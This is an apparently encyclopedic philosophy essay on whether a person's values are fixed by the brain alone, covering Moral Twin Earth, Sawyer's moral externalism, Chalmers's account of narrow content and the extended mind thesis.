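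Moral Twin Earth does not directly test the brain-alone formula. Its two peoples would reason their way to different moral theories, so they must differ inside their heads, whereas Mara and her twin match exactly. *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* (Sinhababu 2018) comes closer to a direct test with a story about a single person. You are in hospital after a spaceship crash, and nobody knows which planet you came from. It seems clear to you that pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley would be wrong. Then a nurse tells you that your ship came from a planet where total happiness regulates moral words, and that the crash must therefore have damaged your moral judgement. Does this settle that you should push him?

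Your brain is the same whichever planet you came from, so on a causal theory, what your word "right" refers to depends on where the ship came from. This would be acceptable for "water", since the forensics team could tell you whether you had been thinking about H2O or XYZ all your life, but it is much harder to accept that they could settle a moral question. You might well answer that they have told you what "right" means in your language, and that you still want to know whether to push him. If so, wanting to do what is right differs from wanting to do whatever people at home call "right".

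### Can the two peoples be talking about the same thing?

Some philosophers deny that Boyd's theory has the consequence Horgan and Timmons draw from it. Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that the theory was never vulnerable, because Boyd puts an epistemic condition on reference. Using a word has to give people a way of gaining knowledge of what it refers to. Horgan and Timmons would therefore have to stipulate both that different properties cause the two peoples to apply "right" as they do and that each people's moral reasoning is a way of learning about its own property and not the other's. They come close to stipulating the second point too, though, because in their story each people's best reasoning leads it to a theory that describes its own property.

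Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, suggest that the two peoples may refer to one property despite their different habits, because some properties are easier to refer to than others. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Our use of "green" so far fits both the property of being green and the property of being green until 2100 and blue afterwards. On Lewis's view, we mean the first because it marks a real similarity between things. Philosophers call such properties reference magnets. If moral rightness is one, both peoples' words could refer to it, and at least one people would be making systematic mistakes about it.

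This works only if such a property exists and attracts reference strongly enough to outweigh how a whole people uses the word. Rightness is an unpromising candidate if physics sets the standard for which similarities are real. Van Roojen answers that the standard varies with the subject, so the properties that are easiest to refer to in ethics need not matter in physics.

In *Good on Twin Earth*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argues that we don't defer to scientists about what is good the way we defer to chemists about what water is, and we don't think we should. He proposes that moral words pick out kinds that matter to moral theory, whether or not those kinds help explain what causes what. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, gets a similar result from a theory of interpretation, on which the correct interpretation of people's thoughts is roughly the one that makes those people most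 reasonable. If both peoples avoid and condemn what they call "wrong", the most reasonable thing for both to have in mind may be the same. But we have to make moral assumptions of our own to work out what that is.

Ralph Wedgwood holds that a moral word like "ought" gets its meaning from its role in deciding how to act. Someone who judges that she ought, all things considered, to keep a promise is committed to planning to keep it, and would be irrational not to. If the word plays this role on both planets, it has the same meaning on each. It refers to whatever makes that way of reasoning correct, regardless of what caused people to apply it. This explains why we would translate the local word as "right", since we would hardly count it as a moral word if nobody used it to decide anything. Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, thinks that Putnam's kind of case fails for many ordinary words,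 such as "friend" and "action", and "ought" may be another.

It is harder to see how a word's role in deciding what to do could single out one property. Horgan and Timmons make this objection to a related view, that the truisms everyone accepts about morality determine what moral words refer to. Both peoples would agree that "if an act is wrong, one ought not to do it", which connects two moral words, but they would still apply those words to different acts.

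Janice Dowell thinks our reactions to the story carry little weight. Competent speakers of English are good judges of what their own word "water" would apply to in imagined circumstances. Horgan and Timmons instead ask whether a word in a language that nobody speaks means the same as one of ours, and knowing English does not qualify anyone to answer that. Muñoz, in *Moral Language and Moral Discovery*, describes a simple version in which pleasure regulates our word "good" and beauty regulates the corresponding word in the imagined language. A careful translator would surely want to know much more before deciding whether that word meant "good".

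Horgan and Timmons treat such reactions as evidence that could turn out to be misleading, much as linguists treat a native speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, they also reply to Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to explain the reactions away. It seems fair to give these reactions some weight, because people have experience translating moral words. When we learn that another culture approved of revenge, we usually conclude that its members had different views about what is right, not that they were talking about something else.

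Boyd can explain this too. He thinks we recognise a foreign word as a moral one because people use it to discuss human goods and harms. If so, something to do with human needs would probably regulate the word on both planets, and the situation Horgan and Timmons describe may be harder to imagine than it seems.

Boyd's defenders could also accept that the traveller and the local do not contradict each other. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (Rubin, 2014) examines this response. The two might still be in conflict. If one person wants to build a dam and another wants to stop it, they are opposed even if everything they say is true. But most people who argue about right and wrong think that at least one side is mistaken, and this response cannot explain why.

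### Sawyer's moral externalism

Mara's neighbour Tomas is unmoved by his own judgement about the salmon. People like him are puzzling if moral words get their meaning from guiding action. Sawyer thinks content externalism can explain them without giving up the link between moral judgement and motivation.

Sawyer thinks people can grasp a concept to different degrees. Two people can both think about penguins, but the one who knows more about them grasps the concept better. How anyone ought to apply the concept depends on what penguins are like, so even experts can get it wrong. She thinks moral concepts are the same, and she borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Greenberg.

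Greenberg imagines a philosopher, Alice, who decides that liberty is the fundamental value and that equality is not a value. She then finds arguments that fairness is really just equality, and she stops believing that fairness is a reason to do anything. She is good at bringing her motives into line with her beliefs, so fairness no longer motivates her and unfairness no longer makes her indignant. But she can still tell fair procedures from unfair ones as well as before.

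Motivational internalists hold that a moral judgement always brings some motivation, so they have to deny that Alice makes moral judgements about fairness without being motivated by them. Sawyer points out that Alice applies the concept of fairness as she always did, which counts against saying that she has lost it. Alice has changed her mind about the worth of fairness, not about which things are fair, which counts against saying that she is only reporting what other people call fair. She is not depressed or exhausted, so nothing seems to be suppressing a motive that she still has. Internalists could also say that her judgements about fairness are no longer moral judgements, but Sawyer replies that they are, whatever Alice thinks of them, because fairness is a moral virtue.

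Sawyer's own explanation is that Alice's false theory gives her an incomplete grasp of fairness. Sawyer therefore limits motivational internalism to people who fully grasp the concepts in their moral judgements. When such people sincerely make a moral judgement, they must have some motivation to act on it. She also argues that someone who fully grasped moral concepts would fully understand morality, so their moral judgements would be correct, and correct moral judgements state objective reasons for acting. These reasons apply to people whatever they want, as externalists about reasons believe, but they would also motivate anyone who fully understood morality, which is part of what internalists about reasons wanted.

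Sawyer calls the whole view "moral externalism". It implies that Tomas lacks moral knowledge but is not irrational, and that if Ines learned more about fairness, her motives would tend to change as well as her beliefs.

Alice is a more convincing example than Tomas. Calling a procedure "fair" both describes and recommends it, so Alice can keep using the word as a description after she stops endorsing the recommendation. Sawyer attributes Alice's indifference to her belief that judgements about fairness aren't moral judgements. Tomas can hardly believe the same about judgements of moral wrongness, so he would need a different false theory, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

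Sawyer accepts that her view, which holds that fairness really is a virtue, depends on moral realism. If Alice's theory were true, Alice would have the better grasp of fairness, and the people still moved by fairness would be confused. We cannot say who understands the concept better without a moral fact that is independent of both sides. Sawyer's realism is otherwise modest, since she allows that morality may be vague, that some moral questions may have no answer, and that there may be no set of rules that captures morality.

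If a community's use of "fair" fixes what the word means, as its use of "arthritis" does in Burge's argument, then Alice has misunderstood what her neighbours mean by it. But fully understanding the word would only teach her their standards, and people can know a community's standards thoroughly without wanting to follow them, as anthropologists often do.

Realism is not enough by itself either. Boyd, a realist, thinks there could be non-human thinkers who understood the facts about goodness but did not care about them at all. He thinks humans usually do care because sympathy, which helps us learn how other people are faring, also makes us want them to do well. Someone without sympathy would normally be a poor judge of moral questions, though Boyd allows that some con artists may manage with a good theory of human psychology instead.

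Suppose a con artist knows exactly how much his victims will suffer and feels nothing. Sawyer has to say that he does not fully grasp what cruelty is. If our only evidence for this is that he doesn't care, her principle is true only because of how we define a full grasp. She needs an independent way to tell what he has failed to understand.

### In the world, in a practice or in an attitude

If Boyd, Sawyer or the defenders of reference magnets are right, facts about the world determine what Ines wants when she wants fair wages. She could be wrong about which wages would satisfy that desire, and so could everyone else in her country. Asking her what she thinks is fair would only be a start, and anyone who wanted to extrapolate her values would have to study both Ines and fairness itself.

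This would not necessarily make Ines's values depend on her own surroundings. On Boyd's theory they could, because different properties might regulate the use of the word "fair" in different communities. But a strong enough reference magnet would be the same everywhere, so Ines and a twin on another planet would want the same thing. The brain-alone formula could then hold for this value, even though fairness is not in anyone's head.

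Moral words might instead get their meaning from a shared practice. Boyd describes how this could happen if his optimism about human goods were misplaced. There might be two or more stable ways of balancing those goods, each of which neglected something important. Each community would also bring up its members to feel most strongly the needs given priority in its own morality. Moral words would then be ambiguous, with a different sense for each way of life, and many moral disputes would come from confusing these senses. People could still be wrong about what was good in their own community. But two countries that paid their workers very differently might both have fair wages, each in its own sense, and what Ines wanted would depend on which country's practice her word belonged to.

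Expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, think that moral words express attitudes or plans. On their view, to call a wage unfair is mainly to object to it. This explains most simply why the traveller and the local disagree, since one favours what the other opposes, whatever has regulated their words. It also fits the hospital patient, who still has to decide what to do after hearing from the forensics team. Expressivism has more trouble explaining how Ines could be wrong about fairness by her own standards, as people often think they have been.

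If expressivists are right, Ines expresses approval of certain wages when she calls them "fair", and we have to look at her other attitudes to find out which wages she means. Her surroundings could still matter, because those attitudes are about things in the world, such as jobs and pay. Suppose she objects to paying any nurse less than a living wage. If Burge is right, what would satisfy her depends on how the people around her use "nurse" and "living wage".

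## The case that values are in the head

People who have never heard of Twin Earth would probably say that what Mara wants is a fact about Mara. Philosophers needed the term "narrow content", meaning content that internal duplicates must share, only because Putnam and Burge had persuaded so many of them that ordinary content is wide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002) describes two ways content internalists have responded.

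Some, like the philosopher Gabriel Segal, deny that the famous examples show that any content is wide. Segal thinks Burge's patient lacks the concept of arthritis and wrongly attaches the word "arthritis" to a concept of his own, for which English has no word. On this view, Ines would want regular elections whatever her neighbours meant by "democracy". That fits if she responds to correction by saying "Call it what you like", but not if she accepts the correction and goes on wanting a democracy.

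Most defenders of narrow content concede that ordinary content is often wide, but argue that our attitudes also have a narrow content that matters more for understanding people. Two of their main arguments concern why people act and how they know their own minds.

### What makes people act

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, gave the best-known argument in 1987. Applied to desires, it goes like this:

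1. Desires cause behaviour because of what they are about.
2. A thing's causal powers depend only on what it is like in itself, so internal duplicates have the same causal powers.
3. Internal duplicates can have desires with different wide contents.
4. So the content that causes behaviour must be narrow.

Two arguments support step 2. First, causes act locally. A fish can affect what Mara does only by changing something in her, for instance through the light that reaches her eyes. Second, we compare powers in the same setting. An astronaut on the Moon can easily lift a weight that someone on Earth can't, but this doesn't make the astronaut stronger. If we put Mara beside her twin's river without telling her, she would count the same fish and oppose the same dam as her twin.

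Burge rejects step 2. He asks us to imagine an organ that is built just like a heart but whose function is to pump waste. Even if surgeons could swap the two successfully, biologists would have good reason to classify them separately, because we usually identify a thing's powers relative to its normal environment. Psychologists might classify desires the same way.

Fodor later allowed that some external facts affect a thing's powers. Being a planet affects what a lump of rock can do, for example, but being in a universe where a certain coin landed heads does not. His revised test was roughly that an external property can't cause an outcome to which it is logically connected. Wanting to save salmon is connected in this way to *trying to save salmon*, because an action counts as trying to save them only if a thought about salmon causes it. *Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) objects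 that Fodor interprets his test inconsistently and that no consistent reading gives him the result he wants. By 1994 Fodor had abandoned the idea that narrow content was important for psychology.

Other philosophers reject his reasons but keep something close to his conclusion. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* denies that every science has to classify things by their internal properties, but concludes that psychology most likely will, given what psychologists are trying to explain. Crawford (2003), in *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws*, also holds that twins belong to the same psychological kind, though not because local brain structure fixes the causal powers of mental states.

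A more convincing version of the argument, in Chalmers's *The Components of Content* (2002), needs no general principle about causes. Chalmers changes one kind of content while holding the other fixed, and considers what the person would do. Suppose Mara doesn't realise that the small striped fish her neighbours call "parr" are young salmon. She would run to the river if a neighbour told her that young salmon were dying in the shallows, but not if he told her that parr were dying there. Both reports are about the same fish, so a difference in wide content can't explain why she responds differently. In one of Chalmers's own examples, someone who wants Superman's autograph may not cross the road for Clark Kent.

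We can also change the wide content without changing the behaviour. If the film star Cary Grant were a hoax by animators and the press, Chalmers's thoughts about him would be about nobody, but Chalmers would behave no differently. The widower still buys stamps and waits for the post, although a fraudster invented his pen friend. Segal makes a similar point about kinds that don't exist. People who believed in witches reasoned and acted on that belief, although there were no witches to give it a wide content.

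A content externalist might reply that the twins do behave differently, since Mara protects salmon and her twin protects other fish. Chalmers would answer that this difference comes from where the two women are now. If Mara were in her twin's place, she would protect the twin's fish, even though her wide content would be the same as it is today.

This seems right as an account of why people act. But a value also determines which outcomes would satisfy it, and people can behave in exactly the same way whether or not they have got what they want. After the secret restocking, Mara keeps counting fish as before, and someone who thinks she has lost what she cared about can still agree with Chalmers about why she does so.

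### Knowing what one wants

Mara may need a laboratory to find out whether a particular fish is a salmon, but she doesn't seem to need one to find out that she wants the salmon to survive. Brook, in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, points out that although we often don't know what a word means, it is hard to think of ourselves as not knowing the contents of our own thoughts and desires. If the ancestry of some fish helps determine what Mara wants, it is puzzling that she can know what she wants without knowing anything about it.

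Ludwig thinks the attitudes we can know in this way are also the ones we deliberate with. When Mara decides whether to spend Saturday at the river, she considers what she is aware of wanting. The fishes' actual ancestry plays no part in her decision unless she has some belief about it. Ludwig considers the attitudes we would still have without our history and surroundings psychologically fundamental, even if everyday reports of what people want often describe something else.

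Content externalists usually answer that Mara's knowledge of her desire depends on the same surroundings as the desire. When she thinks "I want the salmon to survive", "salmon" has the same content in that thought as in the desire itself, so the thought is bound to match the desire. The same is true of her twin. Neither woman has to investigate anything to know what she wants, even though neither could describe how their desires differ.

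This answer works for a single desire but is less helpful when someone has to compare two. The philosopher Brian Loar suggested that we should be able to tell by introspection whether two of our own thoughts have the same content. Kripke's example of Pierre shows how wide content can prevent this. In France, Pierre hears and believes that a city called "Londres" is pretty. He later settles in an ugly part of London without suspecting that it is the same city. Suppose he now wants to retire to Londres and never to spend his old age in London. Judged by wide content, these desires contradict each other, but he could reflect for years without noticing.

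Yet Pierre is ignorant of a fact about geography rather than irrational. Chalmers explains this by giving the two concepts different narrow contents. "Londres" picks out, roughly, the famous city that Pierre has heard of under that name, and "London" picks out the grimy one he has been living in. Both his desires could be satisfied if the world were different, perhaps with Londres somewhere in India. Narrow content therefore seems to be the better guide to whether people's values are consistent from their own point of view.

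The argument shouldn't assume that people always know what they want. A man may believe he wants a promotion when he really wants his father's approval. But his friends could correct him by pointing to his own feelings and behaviour, without analysing a sample of anything. Content externalism allows a different kind of mistake, and it is unclear whether people who make it are wrong about what they want or only about the nature of the things they want.

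### One function, two rivers

If Mara and her twin share some content, it can't be that the Earth lineage survives, because only Mara wants that. Chalmers's account of the shared content has become the main one. Even two leading critics of narrow content, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, describe his programme in *Reply to Speaks* (2021) as widely regarded as the best hope for it.

Chalmers treats narrow content as a function, a rule that gives one output for each input. The input is a possible world with a position marked in it, meaning a person and a time. The position is needed in Mara's case because she and her twin live in the same universe. Mara could read a complete description of that universe, including both rivers and both kinds of fish, and still not know which river was hers.

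To work out the function for her concept of salmon, we take a world and a position, suppose that this is how things really are for her, and ask what salmon would then be. We have to describe the world without using "salmon" or any other word that twins could use for different things. We can say that fish of a certain appearance and ancestry fill the river she has always lived beside, and we can add "I" and "now" to mark where she is. Call the function *n*. Then:

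*n*(Mara's position) = the Earth lineage

*n*(her twin's position) = the other lineage

The twin's concept gives the same two results. Mara would have to conclude that salmon have no ancestors on Earth if she supposed that she had lived all her life where her twin lives, and the twin would conclude that they do if she supposed that she had lived in Mara's place. The two women also agree about places where neither has lived. One example is a planet like the twin's, except that someone has stocked one garden pond with fish from Earth. Each woman, supposing that she had grown up there, should say that the fish in the river are salmon and the fish in the pond are not.

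This doesn't conflict with Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth, because we can consider a possibility in two ways. We work out narrow content by treating the possibility as actual. If it *turns out* that the fish in Mara's river have never had ancestors on Earth, then salmon never had any. We work out wide content by holding the actual facts fixed and asking about alternatives to them. Given that her fish are of the Earth lineage, if someone *had* filled the river with other fish, those would not have been salmon.

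Desires need both. Chalmers notes that the content of a wish such as "I wish I were two inches taller" depends on which situation is actual. We first have to establish who is wishing and how tall that person is, and only then can we say which alternatives would grant the wish. So the narrow content of a desire takes two inputs, a position *c* that we treat as actual and an outcome *w* that we assess. For the desire that salmon survive, leaving the particular river aside:

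*D*(*c*, *w*) = satisfied if the kind *n*(*c*) survives in *w*, and unsatisfied if it does not

With two positions and two outcomes, the function looks like this:

| Position treated as actual | Only the Earth lineage survives | Only the other lineage survives |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's | Satisfied | Unsatisfied |
| Her twin's | Unsatisfied | Satisfied |

Mara and her twin share the same table, which is their narrow content. Each woman's position selects a row, which is her wide content. The secret restocking leaves Mara in the top row, so she has lost what she wanted. But if she learned that her river had held the other lineage for as long as anyone had lived there, she would discover that the bottom row was hers and that she had cared about those fish all along.

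Chalmers deals with Burge's examples in the same way. The patient means to use "arthritis" as other people do, so in each position his concept picks out whatever the people around him call "arthritis". If Ines would accept correction, her concept of democracy picks out whatever her community calls "democracy". Her neighbours affect the function's output, but she has the same function whoever they are. A function can also depend on causal history, so Chalmers can accept Kripke's view that "Gödel" refers to the man at the start of a chain of speakers.

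### Which values could differ between twins

Narrow content would be unnecessary for a value whose table had identical rows. Chalmers has a test for words that produce different rows. He calls an expression *Twin-Earthable* if someone can use it without deferring to other speakers while a twin's corresponding use refers to something different. He excludes deferential uses because they would make the test too easy to pass. Even "zero" could arguably refer to something else if a twin used it to mean whatever the neighbours meant by it.

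His twins must have the same conscious experiences and the same functional organisation, meaning that their inner states depend on one another and on what reaches their senses in the same way. They need not match molecule for molecule, so Oscar and his counterpart can count as twins even though one body contains H2O and the other XYZ. For a general word to differ between twins, it must stand for a different property, and a difference in which things have that property is not enough. Mara and her twin have different friends, but "friend" stands for the same relationship on both planets.

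"Water" is Twin-Earthable by this test, as are most names and words for natural kinds. "Friend", "bachelor", "action", "conscious", "cause" and "two" are not, at least in their central uses. We can sort values in the same way.

| What a person wants | Could a twin's wish be about something else? |
|---|---|
| The salmon to survive, or a ring of real gold | Yes, because a lookalike could differ in ancestry or chemistry |
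| Her sister to be happy | Yes, because the twin would have a different sister |
| Her country to be a democracy | Yes, if she means whatever her community means by the word |
| A pain to stop | No, because twins by definition have the same experiences |
| To have friends | No |
| An inheritance to be split into two equal parts | No, apart from which inheritance it is |
| To do what she ought to do | Disputed |

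Moral philosophers disagree about how "ought" gets its meaning, so they also disagree about whether it is Twin-Earthable. It would be if Boyd's causal theory applied to it, but not if Wedgwood is right that its meaning comes from its role in making decisions, because twins make decisions in the same way. The hospital patient who still wants to know whether to push the man seems to be using a word that isn't Twin-Earthable.

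A word can fail the test even if much about what it applies to depends on facts about the world. Two people who both want to do what they ought can be equally ignorant of what that is. The test shows only that their surroundings don't make them ask different questions when they ask what they ought to do.

This classification gives content internalists a strong position even if nobody accepts their theory of narrow content. Friendship and relief from pain are among the things people most commonly value for their own sake, and Twin Earth gives no reason to think the content of these values depends on anything outside the person.

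An argument from the philosopher Justin Fisher threatens even these cases. He imagines creatures that evolved under a hundred pulses of cosmic rays every second and whose brains work only with those pulses. Other creatures evolved without the pulses, which would disrupt their brains. For an instant, one creature of each kind could have exactly the same brain state while the first was driving down a road and the second was playing the saxophone. They would surely have different thoughts and desires.

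Chalmers accepts this and revises the claim. For content internalism to be plausible, internal duplicates must share both their inner states and their local *dispositions*, the ways in which each inner state tends to lead to the next. The pulses matter because they change those dispositions, which the ancestry of fish on a distant planet does not do. So in the brain-alone formula, *B* has to stand for a working brain rather than a snapshot of one.

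### Is narrow content really content?

Sawyer, who defended Burge's arthritis argument, holds that no notion of narrow content is viable. One reason for doubt is that attempts to state a narrow content tend to bring wide content back in. Suppose we say that "water" picks out the main clear, drinkable liquid in the thinker's surroundings. Several philosophers have objected that "liquid" has its own Twin Earth case, in which fine sand takes the place of liquids and nobody has noticed. Chalmers replies that the phrase is only a rough guide to the function, which consists of its outputs and not of any summary in English.

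That reply works only if there are enough neutral words. Mara and her twin share a function only if they suppose the same thing when each supposes herself in some position, and that requires the description of the position to mean the same to both of them. If every word were like "water", no description would. Chalmers thinks nobody has shown that every word is like that. Putnam's examples don't extend to "cause" or "two", and Burge's rely on deference. Chalmers seems to be right about the existing arguments, but that doesn't settle whether neutral words could describe a whole world in the detail he needs.

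The most sustained attack on narrow content is Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's *Narrow content* (2018). It begins by observing that narrow content is too easy to find. A rule that assigned the content of "2 + 2 = 4" to every thought would give internal duplicates the same contents, but it would be useless. Content internalists therefore have to say what role narrow content is supposed to play, and the book argues that no narrow content plays that role.

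*Précis of narrow content* (Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, 2020) describes Mirror Man, whose body and mind are perfectly symmetrical. He has a human being on one side of him and a wax figure on the other, and he thinks "That is human" about each. One thought is true and the other is false. But the two thoughts are internally alike, and they belong to the same person at the same time, so a function that takes only a world, a person and a time can't give them different results. We could add the thought itself to the input, but then almost any assignment of contents would pass the test. We can construct a version about values in which a symmetrical mother has her son on her left and a lifelike doll on her right, and wants "that child" to be safe in each case.

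Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, considers Mirror Man a formidable obstacle for all future content internalists. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five interpretations of the case and argues that the case does not refute content internalism on any of them. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, point out that Mirror Man has two experiences, one on each side, both inside him. Each thought can be about whatever caused *this* experience. Chalmers had already allowed that a position might have to include a marked experience as well as a person and a time.

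Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, also criticizes the book, although she too rejects narrow content. She argues that many of its examples are beside the point because the book doesn't separate thoughts involving words like "I" and "that" from other thoughts. This seems a serious limitation for values. Mirror Man raises a problem about attachments to individuals, which everyone already expected to differ between twins, whereas Mara's concern for a kind of fish doesn't depend on pointing at anything. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, thinks the case against content internalism would be stronger in a more traditional framework than the book's.

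Bourget and Mendelovici also answer the objection that narrow content is too easy to come by. In their view, a content is something a thought actually represents, and the thought that salmon are fish does not represent that 2 + 2 = 4. The claim that people represent anything narrow is therefore a substantial one. Internalists about content have to show that the function Mara and her twin have in common is part of what they have in mind, not just that such a function can be constructed.

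Fodor had a related worry about his own version of narrow content, which he described as a function from a thinker's context to a wide content. He recognised that such a function can't be true or false. Without a context, it is only potential content. A merely potential value would be even stranger, since a person who has a value seems to want something already.

Chalmers thinks this affects Fodor's function but not his own. Fodor's requires us to imagine Mara's thought occurring somewhere else and ask what it would be about there, so we have to say what makes it the same thought. If only its inner "spelling" has to stay the same, "water" could pick out steel in some contexts. Chalmers's function doesn't require the thought to occur in the imagined situation. Mara, as she is, considers a way the world might actually be, and her belief that there are salmon in the river is true or false if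 the world is that way. The belief already rules out some possibilities and leaves others open, as we expect content to do.

For a desire, the reply needs an extra step, because the function has two inputs. We can take both from a complete history of a universe, including its future, with Mara's position marked in it. Given that history, the function determines whether she gets what she wants, so in that sense it already gives conditions of satisfaction. It is like a standing order to defend the town where you are stationed. The order is complete as written, even though two garrisons that receive it will defend different towns.

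Even so, Mara cares about the fish in her river, not the table. If they died out, it wouldn't comfort her that fish were flourishing near someone else with the same function. Content internalists can explain this, because her own position selects the top row, and nothing in that row makes the other lineage's flourishing good news for her. But this explanation relies on the row, which is wide content.

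### The remaining disagreement

Many philosophers on both sides could accept this much. The brain determines a function, the function and the thinker's position together determine a wide content, and so the brain-alone formula holds for the table and fails for the row. If *F*(*B*) is the function that a working brain determines, then:

narrow content = *F*(*B*)

wide content = *F*(*B*) applied to the thinker's position in *E*

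Some content externalists would reject even this. Davidson and Millikan deny that a newly formed duplicate has any thoughts, so on their views a brain without a history determines no such function. Anyone who thinks surroundings affect the meaning of every word would reject it too.

Those who accept it can still disagree about whether the function is something a person values or only a pattern in how she would respond to information. They can also disagree about what it takes for two people to want the same thing. The philosopher Carruthers illustrates this with two people who each think "I am cold". We can say that they share one thought, which may be true of one and false of the other, or that they have two different thoughts.

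Two passengers who each want the last seat on a bus are on opposite sides, yet we readily say that they want the same thing. Mara and her twin would also be on opposite sides if only one clean river were left in the universe and only one of the two lineages could live in it. Their conflict may seem a good reason to say that they value different things, but a content internalist thinks Mara's concern for salmon is enough like the passengers' wish for the comparison to hold. Burge's astronaut, who still means H2O when she asks for water on Twin Earth, is a reason to doubt this, because the word "salmon" doesn't refer to whatever fish are nearby in the way that "I" refers to whoever is speaking.

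## Whether tools, bodies and institutions can be part of a person's values

Content externalists can accept that Mara's caring happens entirely inside her. The extended mind thesis is the stronger claim that part of a mental state can be outside the body. In *Location, location, location*, Vold (2017) argues that this is essentially a claim about where mental states are and doesn't depend on any particular theory of what a mind is.

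### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin *The Extended Mind* (1998) with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in their head or press a button to turn it on the screen. By one estimate, a quarter turn takes about a second in the head and a third of that with the button, and players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. Their parity principle is that a process in the world is part of a person's thinking if we would count it as thinking had it happened in the head.

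Clark and Chalmers extend the idea to beliefs by comparing Otto with Inga, whose memory is normal. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Otto looks up the address in the notebook he always carries, and walks there too. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, they conclude that he also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. They think that saying Otto only believed the address was in his notebook would add a pointless step, just as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory would.

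Twin Otto is exactly like Otto from the skin inwards, but he once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Clark and Chalmers say that he believes the museum is on 51st Street, and he goes there. If they are right, the two men are another counterexample to the brain-alone formula. Unlike the ancestry of Mara's fish, the notebook entry also changes what its owner does.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because of four features: he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can get at it easily, he automatically accepts its contents, and he consciously endorsed each entry at some point in the past. They are less sure that the last one is necessary, because people may acquire some beliefs without endorsing them. The internet would not qualify for most people, because they don't consult it before every relevant action and don't trust everything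 on it.

### A vow, a donation and a rule of life

Most of these examples are about beliefs, but Clark and Chalmers suggest in passing that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's desires. To see whether a value could work this way, suppose Mara keeps in her wallet a written vow to protect the salmon, and pays a monthly sum to a trust that looks after the river. Her brother Jonah is a monk who lives by a written rule that covers prayer, work and hospitality to strangers.

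| | Does the person consult it whenever it matters? | Is it easy to reach? | Does the person accept it automatically? | Did the person endorse it earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's vow | Only if she rereads it | Yes | Least often when she is tempted to break it | Yes |
| Her monthly payment | No, it runs without her | Yes | It gives her nothing to accept | Yes |
| Jonah's rule | Yes, every day | Yes | Usually, after many years | Yes, when he joined |

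The payment is the weakest candidate. Otto's notebook guides what he does, whereas the bank acts in Mara's place. If she lost all interest in the river and forgot about the payment, the money would still go out every month, and nobody would think this showed that she cared.

The vow is more like the notebook, but Mara doesn't need a piece of paper to tell her that she cares about the salmon. People usually make vows for the days when they will want to do something else, which is when they are least likely to accept the words automatically. The vow could still be part of Mara's values, because she might also resist a resolution that she merely remembered, and that resolution would still be hers. But this resistance suggests that a vow usually puts pressure on a person's values rather than storing them.

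Suppose instead that Mara lost her memory as Otto did, and that every morning she reads "I look after the salmon in this river" in her notebook and goes out to count them. By the parity principle, she cares about the salmon even while the notebook is closed. But the extra step that Clark and Chalmers thought pointless now makes a difference. Perhaps all that lasts in Mara is a wish to keep the commitments in her notebook, and someone who protects salmon only for that reason doesn't value them for their own sake. This is probably the right description if she would stop without regret as soon as someone crossed out the entry. If reading the entry makes her afraid for the fish when the river is low, and she starts to notice things that aren't in the notebook, it seems fairer to say that she cares about the salmon and that the notebook holds part of what makes this true. Even then, her capacity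 to feel and notice these things is in her, not in the notebook.

Jonah's rule comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Gallagher, who favours a liberal version of the extended mind, suggests that social practices within institutions can be part of a person's thinking, and a monastery seems a good example. But thirty other monks live by the same rule. In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler imagines Otto sharing his notebook with an identical twin, Ingo, who has the same illness. If the notebook contains both men's beliefs, their minds overlap, and Otto has no better access to some of his own beliefs than Ingo does. Clark and Chalmers accept that one person's mental states could be partly in another person, at least in an unusually close couple. We also often say that a community shares values, though we normally mean that its members have similar values, not that there is a single copy.

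Suppose the abbot rewrites the rule overnight to turn strangers away. Jonah's values surely haven't changed before he wakes up. The fourth condition explains why, since he has never endorsed the new wording. But he might count as having endorsed it if he once promised to accept whatever the abbot decided. Gertler gives a similar example, in which a woman called Elsa mistakes an evil demon for a good one and willingly gives it control of her beliefs. Gertler argues that the demon could meet all four conditions, although Elsa would naturally think of it as a force outside her. It is similarly hard to believe that an institution's priorities can become someone's own values just because the person agreed in advance to follow them.

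### Supporting a mind and being part of one

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa say the whole argument rests on the mistake of inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are connected. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy, and joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The nerves that make a muscle contract are closely connected to it without being part of it, and Otto's notebook could likewise affect his thinking all day without being part of his mind.

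Adams and Aizawa think we first need to know what makes a process mental, and they propose two requirements. The process must involve content that doesn't come from a convention. Written words mean what they do because people use them in a certain way, but people can't decide by agreement what a group of neurons means. The process must also be of the kind that psychologists find in brains, which follow their own patterns in forming and recalling memories. Tools work in too many different ways to fit any such pattern. Adams and Aizawa allow that a mind could extend into the world, but they think the evidence shows that human minds don't.

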